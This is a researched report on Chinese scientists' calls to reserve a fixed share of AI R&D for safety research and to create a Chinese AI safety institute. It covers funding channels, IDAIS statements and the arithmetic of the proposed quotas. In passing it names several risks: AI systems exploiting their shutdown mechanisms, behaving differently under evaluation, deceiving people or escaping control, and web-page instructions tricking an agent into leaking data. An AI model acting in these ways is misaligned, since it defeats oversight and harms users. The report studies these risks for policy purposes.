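# Chinese scientists' calls for AI safety funding and a national AI safety institute, and what followed

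## The scientists, the institutions and how China pays for AI research

Since 2023, several of China's best-known computer scientists and policy scholars have asked companies and governments to reserve a fixed share of AI research spending for safety. They have also called for a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in late 2023. Some of them launched one in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is hard to tell how much money, staff and power followed, partly because of one Chinese word and partly because of how China pays for science.

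AI safety research is work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. A researcher might test whether a model will help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, or look for ways to keep a system from evading its operators. Much of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, including China's, used the term in this sense. In their declaration, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), they attributed the dangers of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

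### What "safety" means in Chinese

The Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security. Sheehan (2024) warned in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that this blurs the line between extreme risks from AI and a much wider range of concerns. Chinese AI policy uses the word in at least four senses: human control over AI, political content control, cybersecurity and data protection.

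Human control is the meaning closest to Western usage. In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reported that the framework's drafters wanted humans to keep the final say over AI systems and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The framework is non-binding guidance. Version 3.0 was out by September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

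In China, "AI safety" also covers political content control. A standard that the CAC released in March 2025 requires developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions, update the questions every month and guard against 31 risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. The project's researchers took a question about Taiwan's democratisation from a sample test set and put it to a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The model's output was that no such process exists, and training a model to answer that way counts as safety work under the standard.

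In March 2026, China's national emergency response team for computer security, CNCERT, warned of cybersecurity and data protection risks in OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. It listed malicious plugins and known software vulnerabilities, which are ordinary cybersecurity problems. It also described hidden instructions on web pages that can trick the agent into leaking data, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

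Analysts disagree about which meaning dominates. Sheehan sees Chinese officials taking up international concerns about catastrophic risk, while China Media Project argues that political control comes first and that talk of convergence is misleading. Both have evidence, mostly from different documents. Sheehan and Singer accept that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. Those rules matter more for spending, because a company has to pay for content filtering before it can legally launch a model, whereas the official guidance on loss of control doesn't require it to spend anything.

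A Chinese "safety" budget or headcount therefore means little without a description of the work it covers. In August 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its work as sourcing data, generating synthetic data, cleaning data and checking its quality, hardly any of which is AI safety research as defined above. Even a report on AI safety may treat loss of human control as a modest concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank whose analysts ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term.

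### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed national body that studies, and often tests for, risks from advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that all three are technical bodies inside government, focus almost entirely on the safety of advanced AI, and have no regulatory powers. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also do research, contribute to technical standards and work with their counterparts abroad. They cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so a close Chinese copy of the British institute could not have done so either.

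The British and American governments each created a new AI safety institute with its own staff and budget. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts the British institute's budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100. The American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024. The British institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

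The governments of Canada, France and India instead built networks, dividing the task among several existing organisations under a common mandate. A network needs no new bureaucracy, and the government does not have to choose among rival institutions. This was attractive in China, where several groups wanted the role. But a network has only the people and money its members lend it, unless the government adds more. Canada's did, with Araujo and colleagues listing C$50 million for its institute. An institute can therefore have its own funding even as a network, the form CnAISDA also took.

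### Five people

Four of the five most important people in this report work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which trains much of China's technical elite and has close ties to the government.

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and heads Tsinghua's College of AI. Xi Jinping, China's president, has written him a public letter of praise, and Sheehan calls him "perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China". Yao co-wrote the 2023 paper that asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and he helped build CnAISDA. He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements.

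Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He has signed IDAIS statements alongside Yao and was a senior adviser to the international scientific report on AI safety led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts him among the experts with considerable influence inside the Chinese system, though it lists no government post for him.

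Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which has advised the science ministry, and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He co-wrote the 2023 paper with Yao, and his institute co-hosted the launch of CnAISDA.

Zeng Yi, the only one of the scientists outside Tsinghua, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. He sits on the national expert committee and has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a city-level body separate from CnAISDA despite the similar name.

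Fu Ying, a career diplomat and former vice minister of foreign affairs, went on to lead Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She is also honorary dean of Xue's institute, one of the outside bodies that the Foreign Ministry relies on heavily for expertise, according to the Asia Society. In February 2025 she presented CnAISDA abroad as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, but Singer and colleagues did not find her name on CnAISDA's website.

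### Who pays for AI research

China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research and development in all fields in 2025, according to the annual communiqué of the National Bureau of Statistics, 国家统计局's *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026). Companies carried out 77.4 per cent of it, government research institutes 11.6 per cent and universities 8.7 per cent. The company share is almost the same in the United States, at 77.6 per cent, according to Liu Yin, 刘 (2026), in *超3.9万亿元！我国研发经费投入规模持续加大*, a report for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The bureau breaks the total down by type of research, performer, industry and region, but gives no figure for AI or AI safety, so safety's share can't be worked out from the official accounts.

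Public money for AI reaches researchers through several channels. At the Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, Colvin, Liu, Babou and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, examined four of them:

- the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research;
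- the National Key R&D Programs, which pay for larger projects on national priorities;
- the "megaprojects", bigger still and fewer in number;
- government guiding funds, which invest state money in companies.

In 2025, researchers in Shanghai won 5,484 NSFC grants across all sciences, worth 3.91 billion yuan, according to STCSM, the city's science and technology commission. The grants averaged about 710,000 yuan, enough for a professor and a few students but far less than it costs to train a frontier model. The 120 key programme projects that Shanghai institutions led brought in 0.83 billion yuan, or roughly 6.9 million each, and 81 national major projects brought in 2.16 billion. The individual sums in a recent NSFC call on AI for scientific discovery were also relatively modest, according to the University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026).

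Local governments supplied 66.1 per cent of China's public spending on science. Shanghai's government spent 67.05 billion yuan of its own money on science in 2025, nearly ten times what the city received through those three national channels. Part of this local money goes to AI laboratories, because the state chose to set up regional labs backed by rich cities instead of a few national ones (The Diplomat, 2023). These labs include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in 2018 with joint support from Beijing's city government and the science ministry.

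The two labs have similar backers but different records on safety research, so state funding evidently leaves a lab's leaders some room to decide how much of it to do. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three prominent researchers, describes the Shanghai lab as one of the most active safety research organisations in China, while the Beijing academy "has not been a major producer" of such work.

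Companies have the most to spend. A research team led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the big technology firms and the three large state-owned telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. The central government's science spending in all fields that year was 447 billion yuan. The comparison is rough, because much of the corporate money buys hardware. Alibaba alone planned to put more than 380 billion yuan into cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

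Developers of large language models rely mainly on private funding, according to MERICS, a German institute for research on China. Local governments supplement this with vouchers for computing power, worth 1 to 10 million yuan a year per organisation. Cheng (2025) found that local governments rely more on this general kind of financial support than on commands to align AI firms with the central government's aims. In principle, a city could also attach safety conditions to its funding.

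The scientists' main demand is that a third of AI research spending be reserved for safety. Such a rule would fall mostly on companies, and no grant agency could meet it from its own budget. The state would have to order, pay or persuade firms to comply. The shortage of funding affects individual researchers more immediately. One told Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, that safety work had so far depended mainly on people volunteering their time, and that he could not count on it to help his career.

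### How scientists advise the state

Scientists who want such a rule in China can advise the government, but they have no election to influence and no realistic lawsuit to bring. Sheehan argues that senior academics there often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, because Chinese business leaders are less eager, and less able, to shape public debate. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as they develop policy. A few have more direct access to the leadership. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who has written about catastrophic risks from AI, has lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, at a study session on AI. Several other scholars have published their own complete draft AI laws, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* describes.

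One phrase suggests how an idea can pass from an expert committee to China's leadership. In September 2021 the expert committee under Xue Lan issued a set of ethical norms for AI, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not legally binding, and the committee was attached to a single ministry. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for international rules on AI, which used almost the same words. Adopting the phrase cost no ministry any money. Nobody outside the leadership can prove that the committee's text was the source, but the sequence fits the way the system is supposed to work.

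An adviser also has to reach the right part of the state. According to the Asia Society, the CAC controls online content and clears AI services for release, the planning commission steers investment, the industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the science ministry handles research funding. No single body both specialises in judging risks from frontier models and has authority across all these fields. A scientist who persuades the science ministry may gain a research programme but no say over which models companies release.

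Scientists in China also face limits on what they can say. University presidents are generally Party officials, and savvy experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public, as Logogram notes. Some repeat messages that officials have given them. But where the leadership has not settled its view, intellectuals have considerable leeway within their own fields, so their statements are better evidence of what they think. Many of the Chinese warnings about AI were speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so the speakers were probably not performing for foreigners.

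*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a Geopolitechs commentary on Chinese technology policy, says that much of the academic debate on AI governance seems to have had limited influence on policymaking, and that the government has grown more cautious while academics have been debating. The human-control phrase is a fair counterexample, as far as official language goes. Meeting the demand for a fixed share of spending would require much more of officials and companies, because they would have to take the money from something else.

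## The calls to reserve a fixed share of AI spending for safety

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, a group of prominent scientists released a paper called "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". Reuters reported that they wanted AI companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety and ethical use (Mukherjee, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*). *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 under a slightly different title. Four of its 25 authors worked in China: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. Most of the others worked in North America or Europe, including the first two listed, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are both based in Canada. The one-third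 proposal was international and applied to American budgets as much as to Chinese ones.

### Whom the paper addressed and what the money would buy

In the *Science* version, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, addressed the call to "major tech companies and public funders". Each should spend at least a third of its AI R&D budget on safety. A start-up with twenty employees falls outside the request, and so does the part of a state science budget that has nothing to do with AI. For governments, the authors suggested prizes and advance market commitments as well as ordinary grants. (An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, made before anybody has built it.)

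They listed nine areas of research that the money should pay for:

- oversight and honesty, because more capable systems can produce false but convincing output that slips past human checks;
- robustness, because AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations;
- interpretability, meaning the study of how a model arrives at its output;
- inclusive development, which covers reducing bias and taking in the values of the many groups that AI affects;
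- emerging problems that researchers had seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system exploiting a weakness in its own shutdown mechanism;
- tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking;
- tests of whether a model is inclined to use those capabilities, which is hard to establish if it behaves differently under evaluation;
- assessment of the risks once a system is in use across society;
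- resilience, meaning tools to detect and defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological threats.

Most of this is plainly AI safety research. Reducing bias and defending society against other people's AI go beyond it, and "ethical use" could be broader still. The paper also called for national bodies that oversee AI to have far more money and skilled staff than almost any government was planning, but this was a separate request and didn't specify a percentage.

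Their case for spending more starts from the pace of development, with companies tripling their investment in training the most advanced models every year. Developers can make models more capable by training bigger ones with more computing power, but the authors did not expect this to solve the safety problems, which needed dedicated research. Comparatively few people had worked on many of these problems, so more effort might bring progress. The authors also argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They admitted they didn't know whether technical work could solve the problems in time.

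As evidence that safety is neglected, they cite an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about it. The estimate is based on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University in Washington, and its Emerging Technology Observatory. It measures publications rather than spending. A company can spend heavily on safety without publishing anything, and a safety paper may cost a tiny fraction of what a training run costs. So the figure is good evidence that the field was small, but it doesn't show what share of AI spending any company already devoted to safety.

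The idea of tying AI investment to safety funding predates the 2023 calls, in which scientists specified a share. The *Asilomar AI Principles*, which researchers drew up in California in 2017, included a principle that funding for research on beneficial use should accompany investment in AI. A Chinese translation on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website renders this as "some part" of the money.

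### The Oxford and Beijing statements

Yao and Zhang endorsed the same fraction again that month at the first IDAIS meeting, which they convened with Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The participants called on leading AI developers to make "a minimum spending commitment" to safety of one third of their AI R&D, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces their statement in English and Chinese.

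The Oxford statement's wording differs from the paper's in ways that would affect who got the money. It asks developers for a commitment, which a company announces and outsiders can later hold it to. The public money would go to universities and non-profit groups, whereas the paper left public funders free to pay companies too. The statement also covers research on governance, so legal scholars could qualify as well as engineers. Its signatories included Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both language versions put the developers' share at one third, though some press reports gave it as 30 per cent.

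The second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, focused on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. The participants also wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the field would need more money to grow, and asked developers and government funders to invest at least a third of their AI R&D budgets in safety. Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed this one. So did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. That is the closest the one-third call came to the people who control Chinese AI budgets, but neither man's signature bound his employer, and the statement set no date for reaching the target.

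### Zhang's 10 per cent and Lee's one fifth

In late November 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin called for 10 per cent of capital to go to AI safety, Sixth Tone reported. A month earlier, he had twice endorsed a share of one third. Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on safety, a requirement that would have applied to the AI company he had launched that July.

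Zhang raised the subject again in July 2024, at a forum in Shanghai during the World AI Conference (WAIC). He suggested allocating 10 per cent of AI R&D efforts to safety and security, according to Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum. The percentage was the same as before, but it now applied to R&D instead of capital, and R&D is a much smaller amount for a company that builds data centres.

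It isn't clear why Zhang asked for a third in joint statements and a tenth when he spoke for himself. He may have seen the third as a goal for the world's leading developers and the tenth as something a Chinese company might accept. He may also have gone along with a number that other signatories preferred. Citing him only as a supporter of the one-third call leaves out the lower figure he gave on his own.

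Other speakers at the forum described the balance differently. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported investing one third of AI R&D in safety and assurance. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained his lab's "45-degree law", named after the line on a graph of capabilities against safety along which both advance at a ratio of one to one. The lab aims for roughly that ratio. The ratio applies to results, so a lab could follow the law while spending 5 per cent of its budget on safety if that were enough to keep up, or it might need to spend 60 per cent. Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, also spoke of balancing investment between the two, however. Xue Lan asked for more investment in safety research, but Concordia AI's summary of his speech gives no figure.

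### Later requests without a fraction

The third IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, changed the size of the request and how the money would be channelled. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which governments, philanthropists, companies and experts would help to set up. It said the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI R&D spending, a phrase that does not specify a percentage.

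Under the one-third call, companies would choose which safety research to do with their own money, whereas the Venice funds would pay independent researchers. These researchers would, among other things, develop ways for a government to check a developer's safety claims, and eventually for one government to check another's. The organisers explained in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that they stressed funding from many governments and philanthropists because nobody would trust such methods if the company or country being inspected were their only funder.

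The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control. Yao, Xue and Fu signed its statement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the funding request as a call for investment in research on "safe-by-design" AI, meaning systems engineered to be safe from the start, with no percentage specified. Yao and Zhang returned for the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Its signatories wanted governments to fund sustained safety research to strengthen the safeguards on AI models, and to spend public money on securing digital infrastructure and defending against biological attacks. They did not ask for a particular share.

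| Call | Asked of | Amount | Measured as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by 25 scientists, 2023 and 2024 | Major tech companies, public funders | At least one third | AI R&D budget |
| Oxford statement, October 2023 | Leading developers; governments | One third; at least the same proportion | AI R&D spending |
| Kai-Fu Lee, November 2023 | Not specified | At least one fifth | Researchers |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, November 2023 | Not specified | 10 per cent | Capital |
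| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Developers, government funders | At least one third | AI R&D budget |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, July 2024 | Not specified | 10 per cent | AI R&D efforts |
| Venice statement, September 2024 | States, philanthropists, companies, experts | "A significant fraction" | Global AI R&D spending |
| Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Not specified | No figure | Safe-by-design research |
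| London statement, April 2026 | Governments | No figure | Research on safeguards |

The topics of the later meetings may explain part of the change. A statement about cyberattacks naturally covers protecting power grids more than research budgets. The scientists may also have concluded that a fraction no major developer had adopted wasn't worth repeating, though neither the Venice nor the London statement confirms this. Concern about the balance of spending continued. In May 2026, Singapore hosted an exchange of AI safety scientists, with participants from Huawei and several Chinese universities. Its purpose, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), was to drive public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with capabilities.

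### What the targets would cost one company

Suppose a Chinese company spends 10 billion yuan on AI in a year. It puts 6 billion into data centres and chips and 4 billion into R&D. The R&D budget pays 1,000 researchers an average of 1 million yuan each, which comes to 1 billion, and the other 3 billion goes on computing time, data and support. The company would owe safety research the following amounts:

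- one third of R&D: 1.33 billion yuan;
- 30 per cent of R&D, the figure in some press reports: 1.2 billion;
- 10 per cent of capital, if that means everything the company spends on AI: 1 billion;
- 10 per cent of R&D: 400 million;
- one fifth of researchers: 200 people, who cost 200 million in pay, or 800 million if they also get a fifth of the computing time, data and support;
- an equal split of R&D between capabilities and safety, if someone were to treat the 45-degree law as a budget rule: 2 billion.

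The requests from Venice, Shanghai and London aren't specific enough for a company to calculate how much to spend on safety. The largest of the other requests is ten times the smallest.

These sums assume that the R&D budget stays at 4 billion yuan, so any money for safety comes out of other research. If a company currently spends all 4 billion on capabilities and refuses to cut that, it must add 2 billion for safety to make up a third of the new total of 6 billion. To reach 10 per cent, it must add about 440 million. Managers would have to give up much more to reach a third, which may be why someone who had run a technology company chose the lower number.

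But 10 per cent of capital can be the higher target. If the company expands its data centres so that its total AI spending reaches 20 billion yuan while R&D stays at 4 billion, Zhang's first proposal comes to 2 billion, which is half the R&D budget and more than the one-third call would require. The two targets are equal when total AI spending is three and a third times R&D spending. Chinese firms are building data centres very fast, so whether the share is taken from total AI spending or from R&D can matter more than the percentage. A tenth of the AI investment that Renmin University's researchers expected from the big technology and telecoms companies in 2025 would be 49 billion yuan.

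Nobody outside the government can do the same sum for public funders, because the official statistics don't separate out AI.

### Why a third?

Bengio and colleagues offered one justification for the figure of a third, which is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if a company's R&D divides into safety and capabilities, a third for safety leaves two thirds for capabilities, which is twice as much. The two shares are equal only if the company spends the remaining third on something else, perhaps on turning models into products. Bengio and colleagues didn't explain this.

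They also did not estimate what it would cost to solve the problems on their list. Probably nobody could, given that they doubted whether the problems were solvable in time. The one-third figure is better understood as a judgement that safety deserves about as much effort as capabilities. Their other arguments, about neglect and the consequences of being unprepared, support a large increase from a low base, but don't settle whether Zhang's tenth or a third is right. If safety's share of spending were anywhere near its 1 to 3 per cent share of publications, a tenth would multiply it by at least three and a third would multiply it by at least eleven.

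The case for choosing a share over a fixed sum is stronger. Investment in training the top models was tripling annually in 2023. If a developer spent a third of its budget on safety this year and then froze that amount while its total budget grew at that rate, safety's share would fall to 11 per cent the next year and below 4 per cent the year after. Funding set as a percentage rises with the budget and needs no renegotiation each year.

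The weakness of this argument is that capabilities budgets grow mainly because computing power is expensive, and Bengio and colleagues themselves wrote that more computing power alone will not solve the safety problems. If a company doubles its R&D budget by running bigger training jobs, its safety researchers don't necessarily have twice as many good ideas to fund. A defender of the quota could answer that some safety work is expensive too. Testing a frontier model properly means running it many times, and finding out whether a new training method makes models more controllable requires training some. That is reasonable, but it justifies a generous budget for computing power more than any fixed proportion.

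Competition is another reason for a common minimum. Bengio and colleagues argued that without technical breakthroughs, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals willing to take that risk. A company that alone diverts a third of its R&D money to safety has less to spend on competing, but if every company does so, none loses ground to the others. A Chinese rule could achieve this among Chinese companies, but they also compete with American ones, which a Chinese regulator can't bind. This may be why the Oxford signatories addressed leading developers everywhere. Competition is also the main reason to doubt that voluntary pledges would be enough, since the first company to make one bears the cost and its competitors benefit.

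Mukherjee reported that some companies objected to the wider regulatory agenda that came with the quota, saying they would face high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Russell called the complaint that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and remarked that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. Bengio answered that investment in safety had to come fast because AI was progressing much faster than the precautions. Russell's comparison is a fair reply to the claim that AI was over-regulated in 2023, but it doesn't do much to support the quota, because sandwich shops don't have to spend a third of their development budgets on safety research.

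### What would count as safety spending

A percentage target is only as strict as its definition of safety, and the Chinese word *anquan* is very broad. Concordia AI's English summary of Zhang's 2024 proposal uses the phrase "safety/security issues", which leaves open what spending would qualify.

The invented company, with its 4 billion yuan in R&D, might already spend 400 million on filtering politically sensitive content, 300 million on cybersecurity, 300 million on cleaning training data and 40 million on AI safety research in the narrower sense. Under the narrow definition, safety gets 1 per cent of R&D. If the company's accountants count all four items as *anquan*, the share is 26 per cent. That is more than double Zhang's target and most of the way to a third, even though the company has hired no new researchers and would have had to pay for the content filtering anyway.

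Relabelling can be honest. Making a model follow instructions reliably is a safety problem and also what customers pay for. Robustness is on the list in the *Science* paper, and an engineer who stops a delivery robot from failing in heavy rain is working on robustness. An accountant could defend counting that engineer's whole salary as safety spending, but it would be harder to defend counting the work as progress on keeping control of advanced AI.

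The proponents' nine areas partly address this problem. A company could report its spending under each one, which would give auditors a starting point and let outsiders see whether the money went to interpretability or to content filters. However, neither the paper nor the Oxford and Beijing statements include a way to check what companies report. The Oxford signatories wanted independent audits of models and information security, but not of budgets. Experience with other voluntary promises is discouraging. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled them.

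Bengio and colleagues' better reply is that, besides the quota, they wanted developers of frontier AI to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. Regulators would set the limits, and developers would be liable if their claims proved false. A company that had merely renamed its content-filtering team would struggle to make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model.

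If regulators required safety cases and enforced them, companies would have to spend whatever it took to pass, and a fixed share might look unnecessary. But the quota could still pay to develop methods that don't yet exist. Bengio and colleagues noted that the tests available in 2024 could sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but could not reliably rule one out. Companies can't buy a reliable test that nobody has invented, and each would prefer that a competitor pay to invent it. The case for requiring all the large developers to contribute is strongest for this kind of research, because it benefits everyone. That shared benefit is also a reason to put the money into a common fund, as the Venice signatories proposed, instead of leaving it in each company's own R&D department.

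### Money or people

Lee's proposal is based on the number of researchers, which avoids some accounting tricks. Moving money between budget lines is easier than inventing staff, although a company could still relabel content moderators as safety researchers. But a headcount doesn't measure computing power. A company could meet Lee's target by giving its safety team a fifth of the staff but no chips, and the team couldn't run experiments on large models. A company that met the one-third target by buying chips would have too few people who knew how to use them.

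It is hard to establish which of the two was scarcer in China. Fu Jie, who could not count on safety work to help his career, was a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studying the interpretability of advanced models. He told Sixth Tone at the start of 2024 that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding, especially from industry. A modest grant would have let him do more safety research almost at once. But he also said that even with greater awareness, "we still don't know how to solve these safety problems", and money may not fix that quickly. He is only one researcher, and his experience may not be typical.

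A sudden quota would probably lead to a shortage of safety researchers. If ten of the invented company's 1,000 researchers work on safety, it needs 190 more to reach the one-fifth share Lee called for, and its competitors would also be looking for the same specialists. Most of the new safety researchers would have to come from other parts of AI research and would need time to learn the field. In the first years, much of the money might go to higher salaries for the few people who already had the skills.

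Proponents answer that funding and talent grow together. At the Beijing meeting they asked for visiting researcher programmes, conferences and workshops alongside the one-third share, and presented the money as a way to help the field grow. Doctoral students choose subjects where they expect to find jobs, so a credible promise of funding would attract people before most of the money arrived. A target that rose over five years, say from 5 per cent to 20, would fit this reasoning better than an immediate third.

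### How the targets fared inside China

The call for one-third was available in Chinese from the beginning. The Oxford signatories released their statement in English and Chinese, and in the Chinese version they ask developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D funds to safety research (至少将三分之一的人工智能研发经费用于人工智能安全研究). The Beijing statement also appeared in Chinese. After *Science* published the paper by Bengio and colleagues, Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management posted a full Chinese translation on its website. The translators kept the call for a third but left out the comparison with funding for capabilities, which was the only justification the paper gave for the figure.

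Ji's support at the Shanghai forum shows that the fraction had at least one advocate in China outside the group that wrote the paper. Zhang also repeated his 10 per cent figure there.

Open opposition is harder to find in these accounts. In Concordia AI's summary of the 2024 forum, no speaker attacked a spending target. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, came closest when she argued that China is a "leading follower" in AI and that its regulation therefore has to foster development. She was talking about law in general, but a company could easily use the same reasoning against a quota. The forum is a poor place to look for opponents because its host works on AI safety and chose the speakers. A scientist who thought the one-third call was foolish also had little reason to attack an appeal that companies were free to ignore. The clearest public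 disagreement was over the number, with Zhang and Lee both asking for less than a third.

Officials adopted the general idea but not the fixed share. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC in July 2025, includes a call for more R&D investment in interpretability, transparency and safety, but specifies no percentage or funder. Concordia AI pointed out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government. At the same conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the national planning commission, singled out the Shanghai lab's 45-degree law, a principle that does not commit anyone to a budget, as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

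Zhang told the organisers of the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. As a convener of the dialogues, he had an interest in saying so, but he also knows Chinese officials well enough to be worth hearing. His claim is plausible for red lines and human control, because official language on both has moved closer to what the scientists requested. The 2025 plan also includes their request for more safety spending, but it omits the fixed share, which would have let people check whether the money was provided.

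## The 2024 campaign for a Chinese AI safety institute

The scientists who asked for a fixed share of AI spending for safety also wanted China to have its own AI safety institute, and they made more progress on that. It was a smaller request because the government could set up an institute without changing any company's research budget. From November 2023, the government also had foreign institutes to copy or improve on.

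China was at the Bletchley summit when Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation of academics there, although some people had fiercely opposed inviting China. The countries that signed the summit's declaration resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Singer and colleagues write that the new institutes gave several of China's leading AI thinkers a more formal way to work with foreigners on safety and made them want a Chinese counterpart.

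The campaign produced few visible results for about six months. In May 2024, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* described national leaders as promoting both faster AI development and stronger *anquan*, without any apparent focus on frontier AI safety. Legal scholars had meanwhile written two unofficial drafts of a national AI law, whose provisions included a new government agency for AI and licences for certain risky models. An agency that issued licences would have had far more power than the British institute.

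That same month, governments met again in Seoul, where a group of them committed to building an international network of AI safety institutes. Chinese representatives attended, but China did not sign the commitment and had not created an AI safety institute of its own.

### A panel and a website

The first public sign of a Chinese AI safety institute came in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several Chinese members of a panel on AI safety said they liked the idea, in response to comments from Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI. It is easy to agree with a foreign guest on stage, so the remarks are weak evidence of a plan. But the conference is arguably the most prestigious AI event in China, and its host is state-funded, so people who could act on the idea were likely to hear of it.

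Zeng Yi was the quickest to act, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on X on 19 June and calling it "complementary" to the foreign institutes. He presented it again in Shanghai on 5 July, at the forum that Concordia AI hosted during WAIC. Some foreign analysts took the network for China's equivalent of an AI safety institute.

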